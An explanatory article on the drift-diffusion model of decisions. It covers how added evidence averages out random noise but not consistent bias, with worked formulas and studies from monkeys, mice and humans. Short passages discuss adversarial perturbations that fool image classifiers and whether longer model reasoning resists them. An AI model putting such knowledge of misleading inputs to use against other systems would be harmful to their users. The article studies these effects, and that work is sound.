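# Evidence accumulation, random noise and systematic bias: which errors and attacks more deliberation can correct

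## What is evidence accumulation, and how does noise differ from bias?

Evidence accumulation is a process in which a person, an animal or a machine adds up noisy pieces of information until the total is large enough to settle a decision. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the idea to explain how long quick choices take and how often they are wrong. Its standard mathematical form is the drift-diffusion model (DDM), in which a running total moves towards the right answer on average but fluctuates because of random noise. Similar arithmetic applies when someone averages repeated measurements, or asks a computer program the same question many times and takes the most common answer. In all these cases, more evidence helps to correct errors that vary at random. It does not correct errors that all point the same way, which an attacker may be able to produce by designing a misleading input.

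### The random-dot task

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from a single task. A viewer watches a patch of flickering dots, in which some move together to the left or right while the rest jump about at random, and reports the direction of the shared motion. Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, gave the task to two rhesus monkeys. Each dot appeared for one video frame, and 40 milliseconds later the computer redrew it either a small step in the chosen direction or somewhere random. The probability of the small step, called the coherence, sets the difficulty. It ranged from 0%, where there is no right answer, to 51.2%. The monkeys answered by moving their eyes to one of two targets whenever they were ready.

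A glimpse of such a display is unreliable. At 5% coherence the computer places nearly every dot at random, so over a few frames chance may send more dots left than right even when the true direction is right. Over a longer stretch the chance movements tend to cancel and the coherent ones add up. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, tested 15 college students on coherences from 5% to 50%. Accuracy rose from 58% on the hardest displays to 94% on the easiest, and the average response time fell from about 660 to 550 milliseconds.

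Something like this accumulation is visible in the brain. In the lateral intraparietal area, a region involved in planning eye movements, the average firing of certain neurons climbs while a monkey watches the dots, and it climbs faster when the motion is stronger. But averaging over many trials hides the noise in each one. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded from as many as 203 neurons at once so they could follow individual decisions. The combined signal wandered instead of rising smoothly, and the traces from different trials spread apart over time roughly as a running total of noisy evidence would. The signal also helped predict which target the monkey would choose and when.

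### The drift-diffusion model

Let X stand for the net evidence so far, counted as positive when it favours the correct choice. The model describes how X changes from one instant to the next:

dX = v dt + s dW

Here dX is the change in X over a very short time dt. The term v dt is the steady part of that change, where the drift rate v is the average evidence gained per unit of time. In the dot task, higher coherence means a higher v. The term s dW is the noise. At each instant dW is a fresh random draw from a bell curve centred on zero with variance dt, and s sets the size of the noise. After time t, the drift has moved the total by vt, and the noise has scattered it around that value with a standard deviation of s√t.

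The decision ends when X reaches one of two boundaries, +a for the correct choice or −a for the wrong one. X begins at the starting point z, which is zero for a viewer with no prior leaning. A viewer who expects one answer may give it a head start, and this is starting-point bias. The time from the first frame to the response also includes non-decision time, which covers the work of encoding the picture and making the movement. (Letters differ between papers. Ratcliff and McKoon place the boundaries at 0 and a, and some authors use z for the boundary itself.)

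A leaning can enter in a second way. Suppose that "left" is the right answer on three trials out of four. Ratcliff and McKoon note that a viewer could start nearer the "left" boundary, or could move the zero point that separates evidence for "left" from evidence for "right". Moving the starting point gives "left" a one-off head start, while moving the zero point alters every piece of evidence. Response times help to tell the two apart, because a moved starting point changes both the fastest and the slowest responses a good deal, while a moved zero point changes mainly the slowest. When a moved zero point favours the wrong choice, the change is a drift shift, b, and the net drift becomes v − b.

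The DDM grew out of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War. The test is a rule for deciding between two hypotheses while data are still arriving. For example, an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods examines one item at a time. For each item, the inspector works out how probable the observation would be if the batch were bad, divides by how probable it would be if the batch were good, and multiplies the result into a running ratio. Sampling stops when the ratio passes an upper or a lower limit. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the test becomes a random walk between two boundaries, and with ever finer sampling the walk becomes the DDM. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) sets out this derivation, along with the theorem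 that the test needs the fewest samples on average among all procedures with the same error rates. The theorem assumes that the samples come from one of the two distributions being tested, so it does not cover samples that somebody has tampered with.

Mervyn Stone turned the random walk into a model of human choice in 1960. In 1978 Roger Ratcliff, working on memory, let the drift rate vary from one trial to the next, which allowed the model to reproduce the slow errors people often make. Researchers have since used it to separate the components of performance in perception, memory and word recognition. A group may respond slowly because it gathers poorer evidence or because it requires more of it, and researchers can tell which from the fitted values of v and a. Studies of ageing and depression have used the model in this way. Other models of simple choice keep separate or competing totals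 for the two options, but Bogacz and colleagues showed that five of the six models they examined either are the DDM or reduce to it under suitable conditions.

Ratcliff and McKoon advise using the model only for decisions that take a single stage and last, on average, less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds, and they name reasoning as a case it may not fit. Applying it to a person who thinks for a minute, or to a language model that writes out pages of working, is therefore an analogy. The arithmetic of averaging is safer to apply to these cases than the psychology is, provided that later steps add new evidence rather than repeat earlier ones.

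### Trading speed for accuracy

The speed-accuracy tradeoff means that slower decisions are more accurate, up to a limit. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces its first demonstration in a choice task to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer. Heitz also notes that bumblebees and house-hunting ants show the tradeoff.

In the DDM the tradeoff comes from the boundary. With a higher boundary, the total takes longer to reach it, and a chance run of misleading evidence is less likely to carry the total to the wrong side. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate this with a random walk in which each step has a 55% chance of going in the correct direction. With boundaries ten steps away in each direction, the standard formulas for such a walk give the correct answer about 88% of the time, after an average of 76 steps. Moving the boundaries in to six steps cuts the average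 to 32 steps and the accuracy to 77%. A higher boundary improves accuracy only by averaging out noise. Without noise, as Bogacz and colleagues note, the height of the boundary would not affect accuracy.

Raising the boundary is different from selecting trials that happened to be slow. Henmon sorted his trials by how long they had taken and compared their accuracy. In the simplest DDM, with a neutral starting point and nothing varying between trials, that comparison would show no relation. Errors take as long as correct answers, and a trial is slow because noise kept the total between the boundaries for longer, not because the viewer required more evidence.

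When difficulty varies between trials, errors can be slower on average than correct answers. Ratcliff and McKoon give an example in which easy trials take 400 milliseconds and produce 5% errors, while hard ones take 600 milliseconds and produce 20%. If equal numbers of each are pooled, errors average 560 milliseconds and correct answers about 491. The hard displays cause both the delay and the mistakes, but someone who saw only the pooled data might conclude that taking longer causes mistakes.

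In real data, errors cluster among the fast responses in some tasks, cluster among the slow ones in others, and are spread evenly in still others (van Maanen, Katsimpokis and van Campen, 2018, *Fast and slow errors*). Fast errors are typical of the Simon task, where people must press a left or right key according to some feature of an object and ignore which side of the screen it is on. The object's position seems to trigger the hand on that side before the relevant feature has affected the response. Here too, the greater accuracy of slow responses does not show what would happen if the same person waited longer on the same trial.

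To find that out, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance with instructions, deadlines or rewards. Hanks and colleagues changed the timing of rewards. In the fast regime, a monkey got its drink straight after a correct answer. In the slow regime, the drink came no sooner than 600 to 800 milliseconds after the dots began to move, so a hasty answer gained nothing. The two monkeys took on average 159 and 176 milliseconds longer in the slow regime and made fewer mistakes. According to the fitted model, they required 43% less evidence in the fast regime than in the slow one, with no consistent change in the quality of the evidence. This is much better support for the claim that time improved the decisions than any sorting of trials could be.

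### Noise and systematic bias

Noise is error that varies at random from one sample or attempt to the next and averages to zero. Systematic bias is error that keeps the same direction across samples or attempts and survives averaging. Statisticians separate the two with an identity for the mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between an estimate and the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

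The bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Each estimate's error is the bias plus its deviation from the average estimate, and squaring that sum gives bias² + 2 × bias × deviation + deviation². When we average over all the estimates, the middle term vanishes because the deviations average to zero, so the mean squared error is bias² + variance.

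If a bathroom scale reads 2 kg heavy on average and its readings have a standard deviation of 1 kg, the expected squared error of one reading is 2² + 1² = 5 kg². Averaging 100 independent readings divides the variance by 100 but does not change the bias, so the expected squared error is 4 + 0.01 = 4.01 kg². The table compares this scale with one that has the same standard deviation and no bias.

| Readings averaged | Squared error, scale 2 kg heavy (kg²) | Squared error, unbiased scale (kg²) |
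|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.01 | 0.01 |

On the scale that reads heavy, the 99 extra readings remove 99% of the variance but only about a fifth of the squared error. They also make the result look more accurate than it is. Someone who weighs 70 kg gets an average close to 72 kg with a standard error of only 0.1 kg, and no one could detect the fault from the readings alone.

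For averaging to shrink the noise, the readings have to be independent. If the person wears the same heavy boots for all 100 weighings, the boots add to the bias however many readings there are. Whether an error counts as noise or bias also depends on what is being repeated. Suppose the person steps once onto each of 100 scales from different makers, and some read heavy and some light, with offsets that average to zero. Each scale's offset is a bias for anyone who uses only that scale, but across the whole set the offsets behave as noise, and averaging shrinks them. An error that remains however often one procedure is repeated may therefore shrink when the procedure changes.

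A choice between two options also tolerates more error than a weighing does, because the outcome depends only on which boundary the total reaches. A small push toward the wrong option need not make the decision wrong if the true evidence outweighs it. The next section gives the exact condition.

### Inputs that someone has chosen to mislead

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone makes to an input to cause a perceiver or model to err. In a typical example, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, labels it a dog.

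Inference-time compute is the processing a trained model does on one input, for example by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. The warning about slow trials also applies here. A model may write at length because a problem is hard, which resembles a slow trial, or because an experimenter has raised its compute budget, which is closer to raising the boundary.

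An attacker has no reason to supply errors that cancel. Whether longer processing helps with an input chosen to mislead may depend on how the perturbation works. If it pushes every glimpse or sampled answer the same way, it acts as a bias, like the 2 kg on the scale. If it works only on a first glance, or only under one exact set of conditions, further processing might undo it.

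## What does extra time do to noise, and what does it do to a consistent shift?

Whether more time can correct for a misleading influence on a decision depends on how fast each part of the running total grows. In the drift-diffusion model, this can be worked out in a few lines of algebra. In the simplest case, someone else decides when the answer is due.

### Answering at a fixed time

Suppose an experimenter shows the moving dots for a time t and then demands an answer. The viewer picks whichever side the total X favours at that moment. Bogacz and colleagues call this arrangement the interrogation paradigm. By then X follows a bell curve centred on vt with a standard deviation of s√t, and the answer is correct whenever X lies above zero. Zero sits vt/(s√t), or v√t/s, standard deviations below the centre of the curve, which gives

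P(correct) = Φ(v√t / s)

Here Φ(y) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below y. With v = 1 and s = 1, accuracy is 84.1% at t = 1, 97.7% at t = 4 and 99.9% at t = 9. The signal grows in proportion to time and the noise only in proportion to the square root of time, so accuracy approaches 100% for any positive drift. A drift one tenth as strong needs a hundred times as long to reach the same accuracy.

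Both kinds of leaning fit into this formula. A starting point adds z to the total once and a drift shift takes away bt, so the centre of the bell curve moves to z + (v − b)t. Dividing by s√t gives

P(correct) = Φ( (v − b)√t / s + z / (s√t) )

The starting-point term shrinks as time passes. The shift term grows at the same rate as the signal, so more time never separates the two. If z = −0.5, a head start for the wrong side, accuracy at the same three times is 69.1%, 96.0% and 99.8%. If instead b = 1.5, the drift points the wrong way and accuracy is 30.9%, 15.9% and 6.7%. The viewer is then right only because of noise, so averaging the noise away makes correct answers rarer.

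### Answering at a boundary

When the viewer chooses when to answer, the decision ends when the evidence reaches +a or −a. The accuracy formula is easiest to derive from Ratcliff and McKoon's random walk, in which each step has a 55% chance of going the correct way and each boundary is ten steps from the start. Every path to the wrong boundary has a mirror image, with each step reversed, that reaches the correct boundary after the same number of steps. The path to the correct boundary has ten more correct steps than wrong ones, and its mirror image has ten more wrong steps than correct ones, so the first path is (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4, times as probable as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so correct answers are 7.4 times as common as errors, which gives the 88% accuracy in the earlier example.

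As the steps shrink, the walk turns into the drift-diffusion model and the ratio becomes e^(2av/s²). Hence

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

The mean decision time follows from a piece of bookkeeping. The total ends at +a with probability P and at −a with probability 1 − P, so its average final value is a(2P − 1). Noise averages to zero, so only the drift can have moved the average, at a rate of v per unit of time. The average final value is therefore also v times the mean decision time, and

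mean decision time = (a/v)(2P − 1) = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

The hyperbolic tangent term, tanh, equals 2P − 1. As the drift approaches zero, the formula tends to a²/s². A decider with no evidence still eventually reaches a boundary by chance.

Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, tested the two formulas demandingly by using the same three fitted numbers (the boundary, the viewer's sensitivity and the non-decision time) to produce both the accuracy curve and the response-time curve. They assumed that drift is proportional to the coherence of the dots and that the viewer has no preference for either side. Under the model, the coherence at which response time has fallen halfway should be about 3.5 times the coherence at which accuracy has risen halfway from chance to perfection. The model fitted data from two monkeys, and in a series of experiments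 it also accounted for people's speed and accuracy under different instructions about how fast to respond. These results are good support for the part of the theory that concerns noise, but they don't test the effect of a shift, because the fits assume there is none.

### The worked table

Two changes to the formulas bring the leanings in. For a drift shift, v − b replaces v throughout. For a displaced starting point, the technical report by Moehlis, Brown and colleagues, *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks*, contains the general solution, which in the present notation is

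P(correct) = (1 − e^(−2v(a+z)/s²)) / (1 − e^(−4av/s²))

Setting z = 0 brings back the simpler formula. The table uses v = 1 and s = 1, with boundaries of 1, 2 and 4. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, with the mean decision time in brackets.

| Case | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.881 (0.76) | 0.982 (1.93) | 0.9997 (4.00) |
| Starting point z = −0.5 | 0.644 (0.79) | 0.951 (2.30) | 0.999 (4.49) |
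| Drift shift b = 0.5 | 0.731 (0.92) | 0.881 (3.05) | 0.982 (7.71) |
| Drift shift b = 1.5 | 0.269 (0.92) | 0.119 (3.05) | 0.018 (7.71) |

The head start harms a hasty decider much more than a patient one. It lowers accuracy by 24 percentage points at the lowest boundary, about 3 at the middle one, and less than a tenth of a point at the highest. Raising the boundary by 0.5 restores accuracy to nearly its original level and adds about one unit of time, however high the boundary was to begin with.

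If a consistent shift b opposes the signal v but is smaller than it, the decider can keep the same accuracy by taking longer. With v = 1 and b = 0.5, reaching 98.2% accuracy requires a boundary of 4 instead of 2, and the average decision takes four times as long. In general, holding accuracy constant multiplies the average decision time by (v/(v − b))², so a shift of 0.9 would make decisions take a hundred times as long. When b equals v, the shift cancels the signal exactly. The decider is then right half the time at every boundary, while the average decision time still rises from 1 to 4 to 16 units as the boundary goes from 1 to 2 to 4.

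In the bottom row, the shift is larger than the signal, so raising the boundary increases the error rate from 73% to 88% to 98%. The net drift is −0.5 in this row and +0.5 in the row above, so the decision times are identical and the two accuracies in each column add up to one. Raising the boundary therefore moves the error rate towards zero only if the shift b is smaller than the signal v. If b is larger, the error rate moves towards 100%.

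A push of a given strength may therefore reverse the verdict on a faint picture but not on a clear one. A better stopping rule doesn't protect against the push either. Stopping at a boundary is more efficient than stopping at a fixed time, because the decider spends less time on trials where the evidence happens to be clear. Without a shift, the boundary at 2 gives 98.2% correct verdicts after an average of 1.93 units of time, while a fixed wait of that length would give 91.8%. With b = 1.5, the same boundary takes 3.05 units on average and produces more errors than a fixed wait of that length would, 88% compared with 81%.

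### Telling a head start from a shift

A head start can be the right choice for a decider who knows that one option is more likely than the other. Moehlis and colleagues derive the best starting point as (s²/2v) × ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the favoured option. In the table's units, a head start of 0.5 is best when the decider knows that the favoured option is true on 73% of trials. With the boundary at 2, such a decider is right on 99.4% of the trials where the favoured option is true and 95.1% of the others. Overall accuracy is 98.2%, the same as with an unbiased start, and the average decision is about 12% quicker. The second row of the table shows only the trials where the favoured option is false.

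An error rate above one half does not prove that a shift caused the errors. With a weak drift of 0.1 and a starting point of −0.5, the formula gives 29% correct when the boundary a is 1, 47% when it is 2 and 63% when it is 4. A large shift can also push accuracy below 50%, but accuracy then falls as the boundary rises, whereas here it improves.

Response times provide a second clue, available even when nobody changes the boundary. In the basic model, errors and correct answers take equally long, as the mirror-image argument implies. Nguyen and Reinagel (2022), in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making*, set out to explain why, on the dot task, human errors tend to be slower than correct answers and rat errors faster. In their simulations, letting the starting point vary from trial to trial produced fast errors, and letting the drift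 vary produced slow ones. A constant preference for one side, without any random variation in either, also produced fast errors when placed in the starting point and slow errors when placed in the drift.

A preference for the right-hand side helps on half the trials and hurts on the other half. A head start towards the right brings the total closer to the wrong boundary when the answer is left, so those errors happen quickly. A drift towards the right makes the left-hand trials slower, and most of the errors occur on those trials. Nguyen and Reinagel are cautious about inferring the underlying cause from behaviour, because many combinations of parameters fit the same data. They do not regard their fitted values as measurements of what varies inside a rat or a person.

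A preference for one side also differs from the shift in the table, which always favours the wrong answer. Suppose a decider's evidence carries a constant push of 1.5 towards "right", and the two answers are equally common. When "right" is true, the net drift is 2.5 and errors are very rare. Averaged over both kinds of trial, accuracy falls from 63% at a = 1 to 56% at a = 2 and 51% at a = 4, because a patient decider answers "right" almost every time. Anyone who looked at the record would notice this pattern. An adversary who chooses the direction of the push for each input leaves no such pattern, and can create the conditions in the table's bottom row on every trial.

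### Why confidence can rise along with the error

At the boundary, the total has a precise meaning for a decider who trusts the evidence. Moehlis and colleagues show that if the drift is +v under one option and −v under the other, then 2v/s² times the total is the logarithm of the running ratio in Wald and Barnard's test, known as the likelihood ratio. A decider who starts from even odds and stops at distance a should therefore believe the chosen option with probability

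confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

This is the accuracy formula for unbiased evidence, so confidence is perfectly calibrated when there is no shift. A decider who does not know about a shift will calculate the same confidence, shown in the top row of the table. With b = 1.5, confidence climbs from 88% to 98% to 99.97% as the boundary rises, while actual accuracy falls from 27% to 12% to 2%. The decider calculates correctly but wrongly assumes that the evidence is unbiased.

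The decider can sometimes detect the adversary's push. If every honest trial has a drift of exactly +1 or −1, a long enough observation would show that a drift of −0.5 fits neither option. But a push of exactly 2v turns a drift of +1 into −1, which makes the evidence statistically identical to honest evidence for the wrong answer. If trials vary in difficulty, the adversary doesn't need to be so exact, because a drift of −0.5 then looks like an ordinary hard trial.

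People often feel less sure after a slow decision, which the simple formula does not predict. As Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, a decider with a fixed boundary always stops with the same net evidence, and so should feel equally sure every time. They tested several extensions of the drift-diffusion model against new data, and the results favoured an account in which confidence reflects the accumulated evidence with a penalty for the time taken, though the penalty was not perfectly tuned to the task. Such a penalty makes sense when difficulty varies, because evidence that accumulates slowly is probably weak.

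The penalty would somewhat reduce misplaced confidence. At a = 4, a decider subject to a shift of 1.5 needs 7.7 units of time, compared with 4 for an undisturbed decider, and so would feel less sure. But an undisturbed trial with a drift of 0.5 takes just as long, and the decider is right on 98% of such trials. The penalty also doesn't stop confidence from growing with time. Suppose s = 1 and a decider expects drifts to spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. After a time t with a total of x, the decider should believe that the drift is positive with probability Φ(x/√(t + 1)), which includes the penalty. If the total falls at 0.5 per unit of time, belief in the wrong answer is 81% at t = 4 and 97% at t = 16.

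A consistent shift can also distort second thoughts. Calder-Travis and colleagues describe models in which evidence keeps coming in after a choice. Normally, this late evidence tends to support correct choices and undermine errors, which helps to explain why people are usually surer when they are right. When a consistent shift outweighs the signal, late evidence tends to support errors and undermine the occasional correct choice.

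A decider who allows for a possible shift without knowing its direction can be less overconfident, but may still choose the wrong answer. Suppose this decider thinks a constant push may be present, equally likely to favour either side, with a typical size of 1 (a bell curve with that standard deviation). The evidence then counts for less and less as time passes, because the push could explain a long, steady trend. In the b = 1.5 example, the decider still chooses the wrong answer, but confidence in it levels off at about 73%.

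### Why accuracy can level off with no attacker

Real performance usually stops improving at some point, even though the formulas so far imply that anyone free of a shift can reach any accuracy by waiting long enough. In a 1977 review of the speed-accuracy tradeoff, the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren described the typical curve in experiments that control when people answer. Accuracy stays at chance briefly, climbs steeply, and then flattens at a ceiling. He summarised the rise as an exponential approach to that ceiling.

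One explanation is that the drift varies between trials, because attention wanders or because some displays are harder to read than others of the same nominal strength. Let the drift on each trial come from a bell curve with mean v and standard deviation η. Within a trial it stays constant, so its deviation from the mean accumulates in proportion to t, just as the signal does. At time t the total has mean vt and variance η²t² + s²t, and

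P(correct) = Φ( v / √(η² + s²/t) )

As t grows, s²/t vanishes and accuracy tends to Φ(v/η). With v = 1, s = 1 and η = 0.5, accuracy is 81.4% at t = 1, 92.1% at t = 4 and 96.3% at t = 16, and it never passes 97.7%. On the remaining 2.3% of trials the drift is negative, so waiting makes the error more certain, as it does with a large shift. Raising the boundary leads to the same ceiling. In Nguyen and Reinagel's human-like simulation, the average drift at 3% coherence is about 2.3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, which implies a ceiling near 94%. They chose those settings to imitate human behaviour, so the figure is only an illustration.

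Forgetting produces a ceiling as well. In the version of the model that Bogacz and colleagues take from Busemeyer and Townsend, the total leaks away at a rate λ:

dX = (v − λX) dt + s dW

Old evidence fades, so the decider averages over only a recent stretch. If it answers at a fixed time, then as that time gets later, its accuracy approaches Φ((v/s)√(2/λ)), which is 92.1% when v, s and λ all equal 1. If λ has the opposite sign, the total runs away from its starting region and the earliest evidence dominates. Accuracy at late times has the same ceiling. Moehlis and colleagues show that with this runaway growth, some errors remain even if the boundary is infinitely high.

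The third explanation concerns samples that share part of their error. Take n samples, each with variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = σ² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

As n grows, the second term vanishes and the variance approaches ρσ². Each sample's error can be split into a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², and a part common to all the samples, with variance ρσ². Averaging removes only the private part. The mathematics is the same as for drift that varies between trials, with the common error in the role of η. The common error is a bias within one trial but behaves as noise over many trials, like the offsets of the hundred different bathroom scales.

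Correlation between samples keeps the variance of their average above zero only if it persists over time. If each sample resembles its neighbours in time but is unrelated to samples taken much later, averaging still drives the variance to zero, but more slowly. A curve that flattens therefore does not show which mechanism is responsible, and it is not evidence of a consistent shift in any direction.

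### Shared noise in the brain

Neuroscientists have long studied how correlated samples combine, using the simultaneous responses of neurons as the samples. A single neuron in the visual system can signal a subtle change in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer can, but if the brain pools many such neurons, the observer should do far better. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) examined this puzzle in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*. They recorded from pairs of neurons while presenting the same stimulus repeatedly and found that the neurons' responses varied together, with an average correlation of 0.12.

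Even a correlation this weak limits how much averaging can help. According to the formula, with ρ = 0.12 for every pair, a hundred neurons reduce the variance only as much as about 8 independent ones would, and an unlimited number only as much as 8.3. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at most 2.9 times that of a single neuron. Zohary and colleagues likewise concluded that weak correlation can substantially limit what a pool of neurons can signal.

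Later work showed that assuming a uniform correlation is too simple, because the damage depends on the pattern of the shared noise. Imagine one neuron that responds to leftward motion and another that responds to rightward motion, with a decision based on the difference. If the shared noise raises both responses equally, subtraction removes it. If it raises one and lowers the other, the result looks exactly like motion to one side. Neuroscientists call this second kind of noise information-limiting. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* gives a reason to expect it in the cortex, which receives its input from a smaller population of cells and inherits whatever noise that input carries. Adding more cortical neurons cannot average away this noise because it looks like the signal.

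Whether this sets a real ceiling in the brain is in dispute. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded from 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of four mice, which watched faint gratings drift in eight directions. They measured how well a weighted sum of the responses could distinguish two directions, using a quantity called linear Fisher information. It adds up across neurons when their noise is independent. The researchers then shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which destroys the correlations. In the shuffled data the information grew in a straight line with the number of neurons. In the real data it grew more and more slowly, and they described the growth with

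I(N) = 1 / ( 1/(cN) + 1/I∞ )

Here N is the number of neurons, I∞ is the upper limit on information, and c is the average contribution of each neuron before that limit noticeably reduces it. They estimated by extrapolation that tens of thousands of neurons, in an area that contains hundreds of thousands, would carry 95% of the available information.

*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) used much larger recordings, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice, and reached a different conclusion. It examined how the strength of each component of the shared noise, and its alignment with the signal, change as the population grows. The strongest components partly aligned with the signal, but not enough to cap the information. In one mouse, information grew roughly as N to the power 0.52, so doubling the number of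 neurons would raise it by about 43%. The other four mice showed similarly slow but unlimited growth. The larger recordings are stronger evidence here, though both studies extrapolate beyond what they measured, and both find that correlated noise reduces the information each additional neuron adds. Moosavi and colleagues note that the information reaching the cortex from the retina is finite, even if the cortex itself sets no limit.

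These studies examine the effect of adding neurons, whereas a longer decision adds samples over time, which is only partly equivalent. Noise that all the neurons share at one instant may be different a tenth of a second later, so waiting can help even when adding neurons would not. But if the shared error comes from something that stays fixed for the whole trial, such as a flaw in the picture, neither more neurons nor more time will average it out.

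### What the result assumes

The sharp division at b = v assumes a constant drift. If the push changes during the decision, it affects an answer at a fixed time only through its sum so far. A push of strength b that stops after a time τ has subtracted bτ from the total, so from then on it is equivalent to a starting point of −bτ. Further evidence therefore eventually outweighs a misleading first impression, unless the decider has already reached the wrong boundary. A push that grows with time can overturn a decision that was on course to be right.

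The result also assumes that the decider reads the evidence in the same way throughout. Both v and b depend on the stimulus and on how an eye, a brain or a program turns it into evidence. If a viewer starts attending to a different feature halfway through, v and b change, and the table no longer applies.

Finally, the decider must not know the shift. Someone who knows b can add bt back to the total at every moment and fully recover the top row of the table. Extra time could help the decider find b, but only with something beyond more samples of the same evidence, such as a comparison with a case where the answer is already known.

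## Do biases in perception fade when decisions are slower?

People's slow judgments are often less biased than their fast ones. The drift-diffusion model can produce this pattern even if the extra time corrects nothing, because a head start towards one answer shows up mostly in fast responses. A constant push towards one answer, by contrast, affects fast and slow responses alike. Researchers have looked for these two patterns in human judgments, and have also created biases in monkeys by altering the activity of selected neurons.

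### Expectations

Dekel and Sagi (2020), in *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination*, asked seven people whether a small patch of stripes leaned clockwise or counter-clockwise from vertical. The tilt was half a degree, the patch appeared for 50 milliseconds, and people answered correctly about 70% of the time. In some blocks of 80 trials, three-quarters of the patches leaned clockwise, and in others only a quarter did. When clockwise patches were common, people answered "clockwise" to 81% of them and to 44% of the counter-clockwise patches. When clockwise patches were rare, those figures were 66% and 30%. The differences of 15 and 14 percentage points add up to 29.

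The researchers then split the responses at the median reaction time. The two increases totaled 63 points in the faster half and −3 points in the slower half, which is indistinguishable from zero. The bias also shrank as reaction time increased in 48 of 50 people who did a similar task online, and in a separate experiment in which nine people reported whether a very faint patch was present.

People did not have better information about the stimulus when they responded more slowly. In the laboratory tilt task, they could tell the two patches apart about equally well at every speed, and in the detection task, they discriminated somewhat less well when they responded slowly. Dekel and Sagi therefore see no need to assume a fast, biased mental system that a slower, more careful one overrules. They propose that an expectation biases the starting point of a decision toward one answer, and that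 this bias gradually loses influence as noise accumulates.

Suppose the display is perfectly ambiguous, so v = 0, with s = 1 and the boundary at 1. A head start of 0.3 and a constant push of 0.31 then each lead the viewer to choose the favoured side on 65% of trials. But the two differ in how the bias varies with decision speed and in what happens to it when the boundary rises.

| Share of choices for the favoured side | Head start of 0.3 | Constant push of 0.31 |
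|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 1, all decisions | 65% | 65% |
| Boundary at 1, faster half | 78% | 65% |
| Boundary at 1, slower half | 52% | 65% |
| Boundary at 2, all decisions | 58% | 78% |
| Boundary at 4, all decisions | 54% | 92% |

With a head start, decisions that finish early usually finish at the nearer boundary. If the total still hasn't reached a boundary much later, it has wandered so far that its position depends little on where it started. With a constant push and a central starting point, the bias is the same at every reaction time, by the same mirror-image argument that gives the accuracy formula. Raising the boundary strengthens this bias, so a viewer whose slow responses are no more biased than their fast ones can still become more biased by being more careful.

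The expectation data fit a head start better than a constant push. Dekel and Sagi compared models using a score that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and a gap of ten counts as very strong evidence. In the laboratory tilt task, the head-start model scored 20 and the constant-push model scored 82.

Recordings from monkeys show something similar when one answer earns a larger reward than the other. In *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making*, unequal rewards offset the activity of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) from the start of the motion, as a head start would. But a preference can involve more than a head start. In *The caudate nucleus contributes causally to decisions*, explaining monkeys' choices and response times on a similar task required a change in drift as well as a change in the relative distance to the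 two boundaries.

### Illusions that fade more slowly

Dekel and Sagi also tested two illusions in which tilted stripes distort the apparent tilt of a patch. In the tilt illusion, a surrounding ring of stripes tilted by 20° makes an upright patch in the centre look tilted slightly the other way. In the tilt aftereffect, the tilted stripes come first. They appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 600 milliseconds and then a nearly vertical patch for 50 milliseconds. Twelve people looked directly at the patches, and fourteen saw them slightly off to one side. The aftereffect was about half as strong in the slowest quarter of responses as in the fastest.

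In the tilt illusion experiments, ten people saw the display until they answered and ten saw it for only 200 milliseconds. Larger groups repeated both versions online. The researchers measured the bias in standard deviations of a bell curve. A bias of 3 could mean answering "clockwise" on 93% of trials with one surround and on 7% with the opposite one. When the display stayed on, the bias fell from about 3 for responses at 550 milliseconds to about 1.5 at 2,000. When the display lasted 200 milliseconds, the bias fell from about 3 at 500 milliseconds to about 2 at 1,000. Longer viewing does not explain this second drop, because everyone saw the display for the same amount of time.

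Neither column of the table fits these results, because a bias from a constant push would not decline with reaction time, and one from a head start between fixed boundaries would almost vanish after the median response. Dekel and Sagi suggest two possible explanations. The surrounding stripes might produce both a head start and a constant push, so that part of the bias persists. Or something other than the total reaching a boundary might determine when people answer, in which case the effect of a head start shrinks only with the square root of time.

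The two explanations fit the directly viewed aftereffect about equally well, with scores of 118 and 117. For the 200-millisecond tilt illusion, the version without boundaries fit much better, scoring 84 against 128. If part of the illusion is a constant push, someone who decides to be more careful raises the boundary and strengthens that part, so the illusion may grow. If instead there are no boundaries and the whole illusion is a head start, waiting longer always weakens it.

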